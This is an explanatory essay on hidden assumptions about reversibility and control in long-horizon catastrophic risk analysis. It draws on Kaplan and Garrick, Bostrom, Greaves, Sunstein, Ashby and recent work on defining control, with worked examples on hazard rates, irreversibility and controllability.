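# Hidden assumptions about reversibility and control in long-horizon risk analysis

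## What is a hidden assumption in a long-horizon risk analysis?

A risk analysis is a structured estimate of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. It is usually done to help somebody choose between courses of action. Engineers analyse the risks of reactors and spacecraft over their working lives. A long-horizon analysis covers decades, centuries or more, and deals with risks such as nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, supervolcanoes and artificial intelligence. The US Congress ordered one in 2022, on global catastrophic risk over the next 30 years. In response, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examined six hazards.

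A hidden assumption is a premise that a conclusion depends on but that the analyst neither states nor tests. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, give an example, though they use it to show that risk depends on the observer. Some people in Los Angeles had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If someone had asked him whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said of course not. His reasoning was sound for an ordinary mailbox, but he would not have noticed that he was assuming his mailbox was ordinary.

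Two kinds of hidden assumption matter in long-horizon risk analysis. The first is about reversibility, when the analyst takes for granted that the world will recover from some outcome or that it never will. The second is that someone capable will be in control, able to notice trouble in time and steer away from it.

### The parts of an analysis

Kaplan and Garrick reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the set of all the triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. They object to the common shortcut of multiplying probability by consequence, which equates a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people with the certain death of a thousand. Hardly anyone would call those the same risk. The triplets also depend on the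 course of action, or inaction, being analyzed, so they change when the plan changes.

For a reactor accident, a list of this kind may be enough. Over centuries, what happens after the event can matter more than the event, so the analyst also needs a picture of how the world moves from one condition to another. A crude model might have three *states*: civilisation is intact, collapsed or extinct. The *transitions* are the chances each year of moving between states, from intact to collapsed, from collapsed to extinct, and perhaps from collapsed back to intact. The analyst attaches a *value* to time spent in each state. *Actions* can change the transitions. For example, dismantling warheads makes collapse less likely, and stockpiling food may make recovery more likely. The *horizon* is the length of time over which the analyst counts outcomes.

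In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) recommends keeping the estimate of a risk independent of the decision-maker's preferences, which come in later, when someone has to choose. This is good practice, but it only keeps preferences out of the estimate. An analyst with no preferences can still forget to include a transition from "collapsed" to "intact" in a model, and so assume without noticing that collapse is permanent.

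### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

In this literature, a catastrophe is an event that does serious harm on a global scale, but there is no agreed threshold for how serious the harm must be. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, reports one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The U.S. Code (2022) gives no number and defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

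An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, divides it into four classes:

- **Human extinction**, before humanity has reached technological maturity, which is roughly the most advanced technology that is feasible at all.
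- **Permanent stagnation**, in which people survive but never reach that level.
- **Flawed realization**, in which they reach it in a way that is dismal and that nobody can feasibly put right afterwards.
- **Subsequent ruination**, in which they reach it with good prospects and later lose them for good.

Only the first class requires that everyone die. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples of the others: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the whole world, and a climate shift that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. The US statute counts only the potential for human extinction as existential risk, so a permanent world dictatorship is an existential catastrophe for Bostrom but not under American law.

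ÓhÉigeartaigh describes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe in the coming century, about one in six, as similar to the 19% that a 2008 survey of experts gave for extinction before 2100. The figures are close, but they cover different outcomes, because existential catastrophe also includes a collapse without recovery.

To explain why permanence matters so much, Bostrom quotes a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and nearly all of civilised history may lie ahead. Bostrom calculates that a billion people at a time, for a billion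 years, comes to at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. But the argument assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would rebuild. If they never did, that war would also cost most of this future, and the biggest difference would be between peace and the 99% war, as most people think.

### Small chances over long periods

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the rate is 0.1% a year. The chance of getting through *n* years without the event is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance that it happens within that time is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years, if the rate stays constant.

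The table compares this with two variations. In one, the rate drops to a tenth of its starting value after a hundred years. The other uses Willis and colleagues' annual probability of a volcanic supereruption, 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about one every 15,000 years.

| Horizon | 0.1% a year throughout | 0.1% for a century, then 0.01% | Supereruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.07% |
| 30 years | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
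| 100 years | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 17% | 6.5% |

The first two columns are identical over a century but differ greatly over a millennium. Paté-Cornell considers whether the risk is constant an important question for any long-term analysis. A constant rate seems reasonable for supereruptions, since Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to make one less likely. But they note that human decision-makers influence the risk of nuclear war and that it can change rapidly. An analyst who holds that rate fixed for a thousand years is therefore predicting that leaders will do no better or worse in all that time, while one who lets it fall is predicting that someone will reduce the risk and keep it low. Both predictions are claims about human control, though they look like mathematical choices.

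The meaning of the 63% also depends on what happens after the event. An absorbing state is one that a modeled system never leaves once it enters, such as extinction. If the event causes extinction, 63% is the chance that human history ends within the millennium. If people recover within a few decades each time, the same hazard rate means roughly one terrible episode per thousand years.

Small annual probabilities also weaken claims of permanence, because they accumulate. A stagnant world regime with a 0.1% chance of falling in any given year has a 63% chance of falling within a thousand years. Bostrom argues similarly that the longer the period considered, the more likely it is that humanity will leave a long plateau or a cycle of collapse and recovery, either by reaching technological maturity or by collapsing without recovery.

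### Where an assumption enters unseen

**A missing state.** Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an early analysis of accidents at American nuclear plants, objected that there are infinitely many possible scenarios, so any written list will omit some that the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agree, but note that this is equally true of every alternative to nuclear power. They propose adding a category called "other" and assigning it a probability. That estimate can always start from the evidence that nothing in the category has happened so far.

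This helps less as the horizon grows, because a few decades without incident are weak evidence about a thousand years. Even with a probability, the analyst must still estimate the damage, which over such a period depends largely on whether it can be reversed. That is hard to judge when nobody has described the resulting state.

The analysis may also contain a mistake, and Bostrom argues that for very improbable disasters, most of the risk often comes from this possibility. Suppose an analyst estimates the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reasoning has a fatal flaw, and in that case a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the possible flaw alone adds a one-in-a-million risk, which is a thousand times the original estimate.

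**A missing transition.** The three-state model's long-run results depend on the transition from "collapsed" back to "intact". Ignoring extinction, collapse is permanent if the model omits this transition, and lasts a century on average if recovery has a 1% chance each year. An analyst can leave the transition out of a diagram without noticing that this assumes recovery is impossible.

A table of remedies can also contain a hidden assumption. Willis and colleagues list several measures for AI, including retaining the ability to modify or roll back AI systems if outcomes are bad. This is sensible advice, but it assumes that somebody already has that ability. Further down the same column, they write that the response and recovery category does not apply to AI because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. A reader who remembers only the first entry will think recovery is possible, although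 the second leaves that open.

Writing on long-horizon risk often says what "we" or "humanity" should do, which assumes an actor who may not exist. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the criticism that such language portrays humanity as "a single, unified agent". The critics are mainly concerned with justice, because the language blurs who caused a danger and who will suffer from it. It also weakens the analysis by obscuring who would have to act. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2023 count of about 12,500 nuclear warheads, of which the United States and Russia held some 11,100. The chance that those will be dismantled depends on these two governments, not on humanity as a whole. Bostrom uses "we" constantly but is fairly open about this problem, and lists a far greater ability to solve global coordination problems among the things humanity has yet to acquire.

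A short time horizon hides the difference between a long loss and a permanent one. In a 30-year analysis, a loss that lasts 40 years looks the same as one that lasts forever. Congress asked about 30 years, and the risk summaries by Willis and colleagues report whether each risk is likely to change in the next decade. There are good reasons to stop early, since evidence gets thinner with every added year.

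Willis and colleagues found estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that run from negligible to above 80%. Reporting a median in place of that range would conceal the main finding, which is that informed people disagree about nearly everything that determines the answer. Some of them may think leaders have the danger under control while others think luck has mostly prevented war, and a median doesn't reconcile those views. Kaplan and Garrick held that a single number is not enough to describe risk, and that even a full curve of probabilities against damage falls short. They wanted a family of curves, to show how unsure the analyst is about the curve itself.

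### Errors in both directions

Hidden assumptions can bias a risk estimate in either direction. Analysts sometimes assume a recovery or a competent authority that they have no grounds to expect, and their estimates then come out too low. Assuming without argument that a loss is permanent is also a hidden assumption, and it pushes the estimate up. Bostrom writes that one might expect civilisation to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, and that a plausible story of permanent collapse must therefore explain why it would not.

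Greaves also describes a case in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world with the help of AI and looks very likely to last forever. An observer soon afterwards would naturally call this an existential catastrophe, but could not know with certainty that it was permanent. Calling an outcome "permanent" in a scenario is a forecast about the whole future, and it needs support like any other forecast.

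Unsupported pessimism can do practical harm. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes the worry that stakes as high as extinction could be used to justify pre-emptive military action or authoritarian government. If analysts only assumed that the damage would be permanent, the justification depends on that assumption. Assumptions about control can do harm too, because an analyst who assumes that nobody can affect a hazard has ruled out prevention without examining it.

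Paté-Cornell says that a decision to ignore a rare but grave event should be serious, and should at least be explicit. The same standard is reasonable for an arrow missing from a model. If the model treats recovery from collapse as impossible or certain, the analyst should be able to say why. The reasons will often involve a controller, because people have to carry out the recovery. For example, stockpiled food shortens a collapse only if someone is left who can distribute it.

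## What does it mean to call an outcome irreversible?

Time runs one way, so any loss or act is irreversible if one describes it narrowly enough. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, by the legal scholar Sunstein (2008), starts from this puzzle. If someone plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, they can't get those working hours back. If a government builds a highway in May, nobody can use that land for anything else that month, even if a later government tears up the road.

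On the other hand, Greaves points out that even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. If "irreversible" means that a return is strictly impossible, perhaps nothing is irreversible. The term is not useful to risk analysts if it applies to everything or to nothing, so it needs a narrower meaning.

### Lost flexibility and irreplaceable things

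In the simplest narrower sense, an outcome is irreversible if people cannot restore the earlier situation, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. Sunstein notes that irreversibility in this sense is a matter of degree, because people can often restore damaged land, even lost forests, if they pay enough. It is also one aspect of how serious a harm is. Air pollution that kills 200 people is worse than air pollution that makes 200 people ill, partly because the sick can get better. But losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible too, and people don't take special precautions against it. Some irreversible changes are deliberate, as when a country makes its constitution hard to amend so that it binds future governments.

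Sunstein thinks people who worry about irreversible harm usually mean something more specific, and he separates two conceptions. One comes from economics and concerns lost flexibility. In an example he takes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, the authorities must decide whether to open a virgin redwood forest to clear-cut logging. They do not yet know how much the forest or the timber will be worth. If they wait, they can still log the forest later, but if they log it now, they cannot preserve it when better information arrives. The extra value of keeping such a choice open is called quasi-option value.

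Sunstein's other conception comes from environmental ethics and concerns things that have no substitute. When a species of tiger dies out, people think that even a generous payment would not fully make up for the loss. This does not make tigers infinitely valuable, since people will pay only a limited amount to protect a species.

A loss can be irreversible because it reduces flexibility or because it destroys something irreplaceable, and either can happen without the other. A factory owner who buys a custom-built machine with no resale value has lost flexibility, but nothing irreplaceable. Now suppose the authorities already know everything they will ever know about the redwoods. They would learn nothing by waiting, so the quasi-option value of waiting is zero, but the trees are still irreplaceable. An analyst who counts only the value of flexibility therefore leaves out the loss of irreplaceable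 things, which is part of what people fear.

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, divides the word differently, into thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. He asks what kinds of thing each sense applies to, and whether it only describes them or also evaluates them. Everyday examples show how different the senses are:

- **Thermodynamic:** ink that has spread through a glass of water will not gather itself into a drop again. Nearly every real physical process is irreversible in this sense, including harmless ones.
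- **Medical:** blindness from a damaged optic nerve is irreversible because no known treatment restores sight. A new treatment could change that.
- **Economic:** money that a company has spent on advertising is a sunk cost, which it cannot get back by changing its mind.

Money spent on cutting emissions is largely a sunk cost, so it is also largely irreversible in the economic sense. As Sunstein points out, this means that a decision about environmental policy can involve irreversible losses on both sides. An argument that mentions only the losses on one side is incomplete.

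### How environmental scientists use the word

Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed how scientists use these terms. They read 996 articles in full and found 91, published between 1997 and 2023, in which irreversibility or reversibility played a substantial part. More than half of the 91 used it as a key criterion or category, but 74.7% of the 91 did not define it.

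Buhr and colleagues accept that specialists may share a definition without writing it down, so a missing definition is not always a mistake. Their sample also leaves out books and research that treats society and ecosystems as one system. An unwritten definition causes problems when a result reaches readers who do not share it. The reviewers note that researchers may think of recovery over centuries, while ecosystem managers think in years or decades.

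The articles used "irreversible" in two main ways. Some used it relatively, for changes that will not reverse within a period that matters to people. Others used it categorically, for changes that can never be reversed, such as extinction. The relative use is so common that one article on tipping points (thresholds beyond which a system moves by itself to a different state) used the phrase "permanently irreversible" for the categorical kind.

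Even careful definitions of irreversibility can disagree. Buhr and colleagues quote two from the glossaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In the fifth assessment report, a changed state is irreversible if natural recovery takes much longer than the change took, while in the sixth, recovery must take much longer than the "time scale of interest".

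The older and newer definitions of irreversibility can give opposite answers. Suppose a forest dies back over 10 years and would regrow by itself in 80. The loss is irreversible under the older definition, because regrowth takes much longer than the dieback, but reversible under the newer one if the analyst is interested in the next 200 years. Now suppose an ice sheet takes a thousand years to melt and a thousand to regrow. That loss is reversible under the older definition but irreversible under the newer one for anyone interested in the next century.

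Both definitions also count only recovery through natural processes. That works for describing the climate system, but a risk analyst usually wants to know whether people could repair the damage. The forest might return in 40 years if people replanted it.

"Irreversible" is a neutral term in thermodynamics, but Buhr and colleagues conclude that in environmental research it has become what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. It often serves as a warning. Among 319 further articles that used the terms only in passing, 38.1% contained a warning, and 65.3% did not specify what the terms meant. The warnings may well be justified, but readers cannot check them without knowing what would count as a reversal.

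Philosophers have continued to work on the concept. *A Conceptualisation of Irreversibility for Sustainable Development* (Jodoin, 2024) revisits it for the field that Manson examined.

### Revoking, restoring and compensating

People often call a policy reversible when they mean only that somebody could cancel it. Revoking a decision, restoring a state, and compensating for an effect can each succeed where the others fail. Revoking a decision means stopping or withdrawing it. Restoring a state means bringing back the earlier conditions. Compensating for an effect means giving the people who suffered it something of comparable worth.

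Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, sets two conditions for a reversible technology. Society must be able to stop developing and deploying it, and must also be able to undo its undesirable outcomes. A government can meet the first condition by closing its reactors, but the radioactive waste they have already produced remains. Bergen cites disposal timescales of 5,000 to 200,000 years for long-lived waste, depending on the fuel cycle.

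Revoking an action can itself be hard. In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, Verbruggen (2013) measures how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it, which depends on time. For example, cancelling a dam is cheap while it exists only on paper but expensive once the concrete is in place. Some of the difficulty is psychological. Sunstein describes an American case in which Judge Stephen Breyer argued that officials are less likely to abandon a nearly completed project than one that has just started. If they examine the environmental effects too late, they may be unwilling to cancel the project even though they still have the legal power to do so.

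Cancelling the cause of a change may also fail to restore the original state. In a 2014 definition that Buhr and colleagues quote, the climate scientist Tim Lenton calls a change past a tipping point irreversible if the system does not recover when the pressure on it falls back below that point. The pressure must fall further before the system recovers. For example, according to Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023), regrowing Greenland's lost ice would take far longer than losing it, and the global temperature would have to drop below its pre-industrial level.

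Whether anything can adequately compensate for a loss is a separate question. In a 1987 case that Sunstein discusses, the US Supreme Court held that money can seldom make up for environmental injury, which it described as often "permanent or at least of long duration, i.e., irreparable". This wording conflates permanence, long duration and irreparability. An oil spill may last for decades and still end. Money may be a poor substitute for a beach even if the beach recovers in five years, and it may be a good substitute for a destroyed warehouse that is never rebuilt.

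Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, or if the available remedies are inadequate. He adds that outsiders may never know whether they are adequate. Analysts who treat a loss as fully compensated are therefore judging what the victims would accept, usually without asking them.

### Four questions that complete the claim

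A practical definition is that an outcome is irreversible if a given actor cannot undo it within a given time without unbearable sacrifice. A claim of irreversibility is incomplete unless it specifies what is to be restored, by whom, by when, and with how much sacrifice.

In an invented case, loggers have cleared most of an island, and a species of songbird has died out in the wild. A zoo still keeps 60 of the birds. One small patch of the old forest remains, and the rest would need about 80 years to grow back. Whether the loss is irreversible depends on how one completes the claim.

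| What is to be restored | By whom | At what cost | By when | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wild flock in the remaining patch | The zoo and the owner of the patch | $10 million | 15 years | No, if the released birds survive |
| The wild population across the island | The government | Replanting, and buying out farms | 30 years | Yes, because the forest needs 80 |
| The wild population across the island | The government | Replanting, and buying out farms | 150 years | Probably not |
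| Songs that young birds learned from wild adults | Anyone | Any | Ever | Yes, unless somebody recorded them |

Verbruggen defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore the functional performance of a system. How far one thing can replace another depends on how much people value the original's function relative to its strict identity. Another species might replace a bird lost from an island if the bird matters only for spreading seeds, but not if people value that particular species.

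A loss is recoverable if the system can return to an acceptable state, even if that state differs from the original. A conservation agency might accept captive-bred birds that sing different songs, but islanders who grew up with the old songs might not. The analyst also has to decide how close to the original is close enough. One climate study in Buhr and colleagues' sample defines this explicitly. Part of the climate counts as restored if, after people have removed excess carbon dioxide from the air, its average state lies within the natural variation of a world that never had the excess.

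Whether a loss is reversible depends on who is trying to reverse it. The zoo can breed birds but cannot replant an island it does not own, and the government can replant the island but may know nothing about breeding birds. The islanders may be able to do neither, so a loss that a rich government can reverse may be irreversible for the people who live with it.

Buhr and colleagues observe that "irreversible" sometimes means that the people involved have decided a change is too costly to reverse. If the government refuses to buy out the farms, the bird will not return to most of the island, but the obstacle is a budget decision. An analyst who writes only "irreversible" presents that decision as a fact of nature, and readers will not think to ask the government to change it.

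Whether a loss is reversible depends on the deadline, but a longer deadline does not always make the loss easier to reverse. It gives the forest time to regrow, but it also gives the captive birds more time to die of disease or become inbred. Buhr and colleagues quote influential work on climate tipping points that distinguishes a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A reforestation plan that takes 150 years succeeds only within the ethical horizon.

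If the captive birds die too, the loss looks absolute, though Buhr and colleagues mention that developers of "de-extinction" technologies claim they can overcome extinction. If those technologies worked, people would still have to decide whether a reconstructed bird counted as a member of the original species.

### Does an existential catastrophe have to be permanent?

Greaves tests definitions of existential catastrophe such as Bostrom's by asking what humanity's "potential" means. One answer is the value of the best future still possible. On that reading, even a terrible event might not destroy any potential, because some extremely unlikely route back to the best future nearly always remains.

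Greaves gives a less exotic example, a version of the totalitarian takeover in which the regime will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it. The best possible future can still happen, but most people would want to count the takeover as an existential catastrophe. A definition that requires escape to be impossible therefore leaves out a case that it should include.

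Greaves's solution is to use expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

V − V_C > α(V − V_X)

Here V is the expected value of the future as things stand, V_C is its expected value if *C* happens, and V_X is its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. The fraction α sets how large the loss must be. Greaves suggests that either 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

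Suppose V is 100, V_X is 0, a future under the regime is worth 0, and overthrowing the regime would restore the full 100. With a 1% chance of overthrow, V_C is 1, so the takeover destroys 99% of the expected value and counts as an existential catastrophe even though escape is possible. The takeover counts as long as the chance of overthrow is below 10% if α is 90%, or below 50% if α is 50%.

The 1% in this example is the chance that the regime *ever* falls. If the chance were 1% each year, the regime would almost certainly fall within a thousand years. An analyst who writes "a 1% chance of recovery" without giving a period could mean either.

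If the rebels succeed, Greaves would describe the history as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future. Under a definition that requires the loss to be permanent in fact, the takeover would never have been an existential catastrophe. Both usages are coherent, but an analyst has to choose one before estimating a probability.

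A large loss of expected value need not be permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all living in torment, before things return to normal by 2200. With enough victims, this would satisfy the inequality. Greaves considers the case unrealistic and suggests that one might add a permanence condition to exclude it. One version requires that, at every later date, a large fraction of the value of the future from that date onwards is gone. The sadist's crime fails this test after 2200, because the future from then on is as good as it would have been without the crime.

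Whether a loss is permanent also doesn't depend on what anyone knows about it. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself impossible to remove, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else has good reason to hope for a revolution. If they later discover the truth, their estimate of the future's value collapses, but the discovery itself does no damage. To avoid counting the discovery as a catastrophe, Greaves calculates V_C from what *C* would cause, ignoring what news of *C* would reveal about the past. The loss became permanent when the dictators secured their power, even though the public had no way to know.

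### When recovery has not happened yet

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a loss is permanent because nobody has recovered from it yet. A society still in ruins a century after a collapse may never recover, or it may just be recovering slowly.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, shows how much years without recovery should raise the probability that recovery is impossible. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds between the hypothesis that recovery is impossible and the hypothesis that it has a fixed chance *r* of happening each year. After *n* years without recovery, the probability that it is impossible is 1/(1 + (1 − r)ⁿ).

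| Years without recovery | Probability that recovery is impossible, if the alternative is 1% a year | The same, if the alternative is 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 51% |
| 100 | 73% | 52% |
| 300 | 95% | 57% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 73% |

A hundred years without recovery is fairly good evidence against a fast recovery, but very weak evidence against a slow one. The probability of permanence never quite reaches 100% in either column. Stronger evidence has to come from knowing why recovery cannot happen. If the last captive birds are dead and no tissue survives, we can judge whether the songbird will return without waiting a thousand years.

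The two hypotheses are a simplification, because the chance of recovery can change. Survivors might build up farming and trade, which would raise it, or use up the remaining accessible fuel and metal, which could lower it. Giving the probability of recovery by each of several dates is therefore more informative. An estimate of 30% within a century and 80% within a thousand years describes a very different collapse from one of 30% within a century and 35% within a thousand. With either estimate, analysts also need to state which conditions would count as recovery, who would have to bring them about, and what resources those people would have.

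## What does it mean for someone to be in control?

People usually have to carry out a recovery, so an analyst who calls a loss recoverable is often assuming that somebody is in control. To be in control, a person or organisation must at least have some way of getting from the present state to the desired one.

### Reaching the desired state

In engineering, a system is controllable if some sequence of available inputs can bring it from its present state to the desired one in finite time. Textbooks usually require this for every pair of starting and final states.

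Suppose an operator has two water tanks, one above the other, and a pump that can add water to the upper tank or remove it. Every hour, half the water in the upper tank drains into the lower one, which has no outlet. Both tanks start empty, and the operator wants 10 litres in the lower tank and none in the upper. The operator adds 20 litres, waits an hour while 10 of them drain down, and pumps the other 10 back out. If somebody blocks the pipe between the tanks, the operator can no longer affect the lower one.

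Engineers can test for this with algebra. Let the vector x hold the *n* quantities that describe the system (here, the two water levels), and let u be the amount pumped. Each hour, the levels change according to x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), where A describes the draining and B the effect of the pump. With a single input, the system is controllable if the vectors B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B are linearly independent, that is, if none is a combination of the others. Here B = (1, 0), because the pump acts only on the upper tank, and AB = (½, ½), because half the added water has moved down an hour later. These vectors are independent, so the system passes the test. It would fail if the pipe were blocked, because both vectors would then be (1, 0).

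Yet an operator who lets too much water into the lower tank can never get it out. The test misses this because the equations allow a negative amount of water in the upper tank, which would draw water back up from the lower one. Real inputs and states have limits, and within those limits a system may be easy to move in one direction but impossible to move back.

A system also counts as controllable whether or not anyone is at the pump, because controllability means only that a suitable sequence of inputs exists. Even if engineers have computed every state from which the target can still be reached, somebody has to know which inputs to use, choose to use them and act in time. A system that reaches the target may also not stay there.

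### Having enough responses

To hold a system steady while conditions change, a controller needs enough different responses. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. He made it a central principle of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

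Suppose a heater is meant to keep a room at 20°C. Depending on the weather, the unheated room would cool by 0, 5, 10 or 15 degrees. The heater has only two settings, off and on, and "on" adds 10 degrees.

| Cooling due to the weather | Room with heater off | Room with heater on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 20°C | 30°C |
| 5 degrees | 15°C | 25°C |
| 10 degrees | 10°C | 20°C |
| 15 degrees | 5°C | 15°C |

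Every temperature within a column is different, so one setting cannot produce the same temperature in two kinds of weather. With four kinds of weather and only two settings, the room's temperature must therefore vary between at least two values. The best available policy keeps the room at 20°C in two kinds of weather and 15°C in the other two. A heater that could add 0, 5, 10 or 15 degrees could keep it at 20°C in all four.

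In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* different outcomes, provided that the same response to two disturbances always gives two outcomes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the logarithmic form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) is the variety of disturbances, and V(R) is the variety of responses. K is the reduction from buffering, which is passive protection such as insulation. With base-2 logarithms and no buffering, the example gives 2 − 1 = 1, which corresponds to two temperatures.

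Meeting the minimum set by the law is not enough for control. A heater that could add 20, 25, 30 or 35 degrees would have enough settings to keep the room at a steady temperature, but that temperature would be 40°C. The minimum is also harder to meet over long horizons, because a controller will encounter more kinds of disturbance over a century than over a year, including some that nobody has listed.

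### Setting goals and achieving them

Tanks and heaters have an outside operator who already knows what to aim for, but governments have to choose their goals, and they depend on people who have goals of their own. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of the writing on losing control of AI never explains what control is. It defines control broadly enough to cover both cases, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do. Someone who hopes to win the lottery is not in control either, even if they win, because they could not do it reliably.

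The definition separates the actor that sets a goal from the system the actor uses to achieve it, though the two can overlap. In the Apollo programme, the US government set the goal of landing a person on the Moon. The system for achieving it included up to 400,000 workers, some of them in the government.

Chin and colleagues set four requirements for control, including that the actor can set goals and change them when circumstances change. A deadlocked parliament still exists, but it cannot set goals by passing laws. Being unable to give up a goal can be just as damaging. A tourist who insists on taking a blocked road to the airport, rather than finding another route or booking a later flight, may lose the whole holiday.

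The system also needs a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. Each step can fail:

- **Sensing:** ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, which led to the loss of the aircraft.
- **Deciding:** before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the danger that its rubber seals would fail in the cold, but managers launched it anyway.
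- **Intervening:** France's Maginot Line was a sophisticated set of fortifications, but the German army went around it through Belgium.

Timing matters at every step. A doctor may choose the right antibiotic and still lose the patient if it arrives too late.

Control also requires Ashby's requisite variety. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice, and only the latter counts. In 2014 the Swiss air force had aircraft but flew only in business hours, so when an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on France and Italy. A system may also handle single cases well but fail when there are many at once. For example, a missile defence that can shoot down any one missile may fail against a thousand simultaneously.

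Finally, the parts of the system must have sufficiently aligned goals, though only where their work meets. The bank Wells Fargo was accused of pushing its staff too hard to sell extra accounts to existing customers, which gave staff a reason to open fake ones. When a delivery driver steals a truck full of parcels, the company loses control of its deliveries even though the driver still controls the truck. Companies can tighten the rules to prevent this, but stricter rules also leave drivers fewer ways to respond when a road is closed.

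These requirements overlap. The Challenger disaster involved a bad decision, a lack of variety, because the seals could not cope with the cold, and a misalignment between the goals of launching often and launching safely. The list therefore works better as questions to ask than as a way to sort failures into four types.

### In control of what, and at what level?

Chin and colleagues conclude that control is always relative to an actor and a level of decision. A company can lose control of one truck and still deliver the goods with another. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York. The survivors lost their belongings and were delayed, but they were alive and could still reach America.

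The same actor can also be in control of one goal and not of another. A health ministry may be able to keep deaths from an epidemic below a million but not below a thousand. This matters for risk analysis because Chin and colleagues deliberately set no fixed thresholds for "plausibly" and "reliably". An analyst can make almost any actor look in control by choosing a modest enough goal, so the analyst should state the goal before judging control.

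In *A new control problem?*, a philosophical essay on robots and AI, Nyholm (2022) adds that control comes in degrees. It can be direct, as when a driver turns the wheel, or indirect, as when a passenger gives the driver instructions. It can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control of a car in rain and when tired, while a poor one may keep control only in good conditions. Analysts of catastrophe need to know how robust control is, because the institutions they study may have to work without electricity, telephones or half their staff.

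Nyholm lists five aspects of control: whether a thing does what one wants, whether one understands it, and whether one can monitor it, intervene in it, and change or stop it. Different people may hold different aspects. Engineers may understand a dam while operators monitor it and a minister has the power to close it. Each of them then has some control, but none has much unless they work together.

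### Can humanity be in control?

Writers on long-run risk often ask whether humanity will stay in control of its future. Chin and colleagues treat humanity as an actor but concede that it has no defined authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. Its goals emerge from what billions of people and many institutions do.

Some writers conclude that people have no control to lose. The computer scientist Edward Lee compares technology to evolving organisms. People introduce the mutations, the technologies that spread best survive, and these then shape the people who develop the next ones. In Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020), Lee raises the possibility that we "never really had control". Watson and Brezovec, whose 2025 work Chin and colleagues discuss, start from a theory in which social systems continually reproduce themselves according to their own logic. On that view, an outsider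 can disturb a society or a political system but never direct it.

Another objection is that a collective has no agreed goal. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on competing ideas of control, quotes the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who argued in 1973 that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good. If so, even a perfectly obedient world administration would not know what to aim for.

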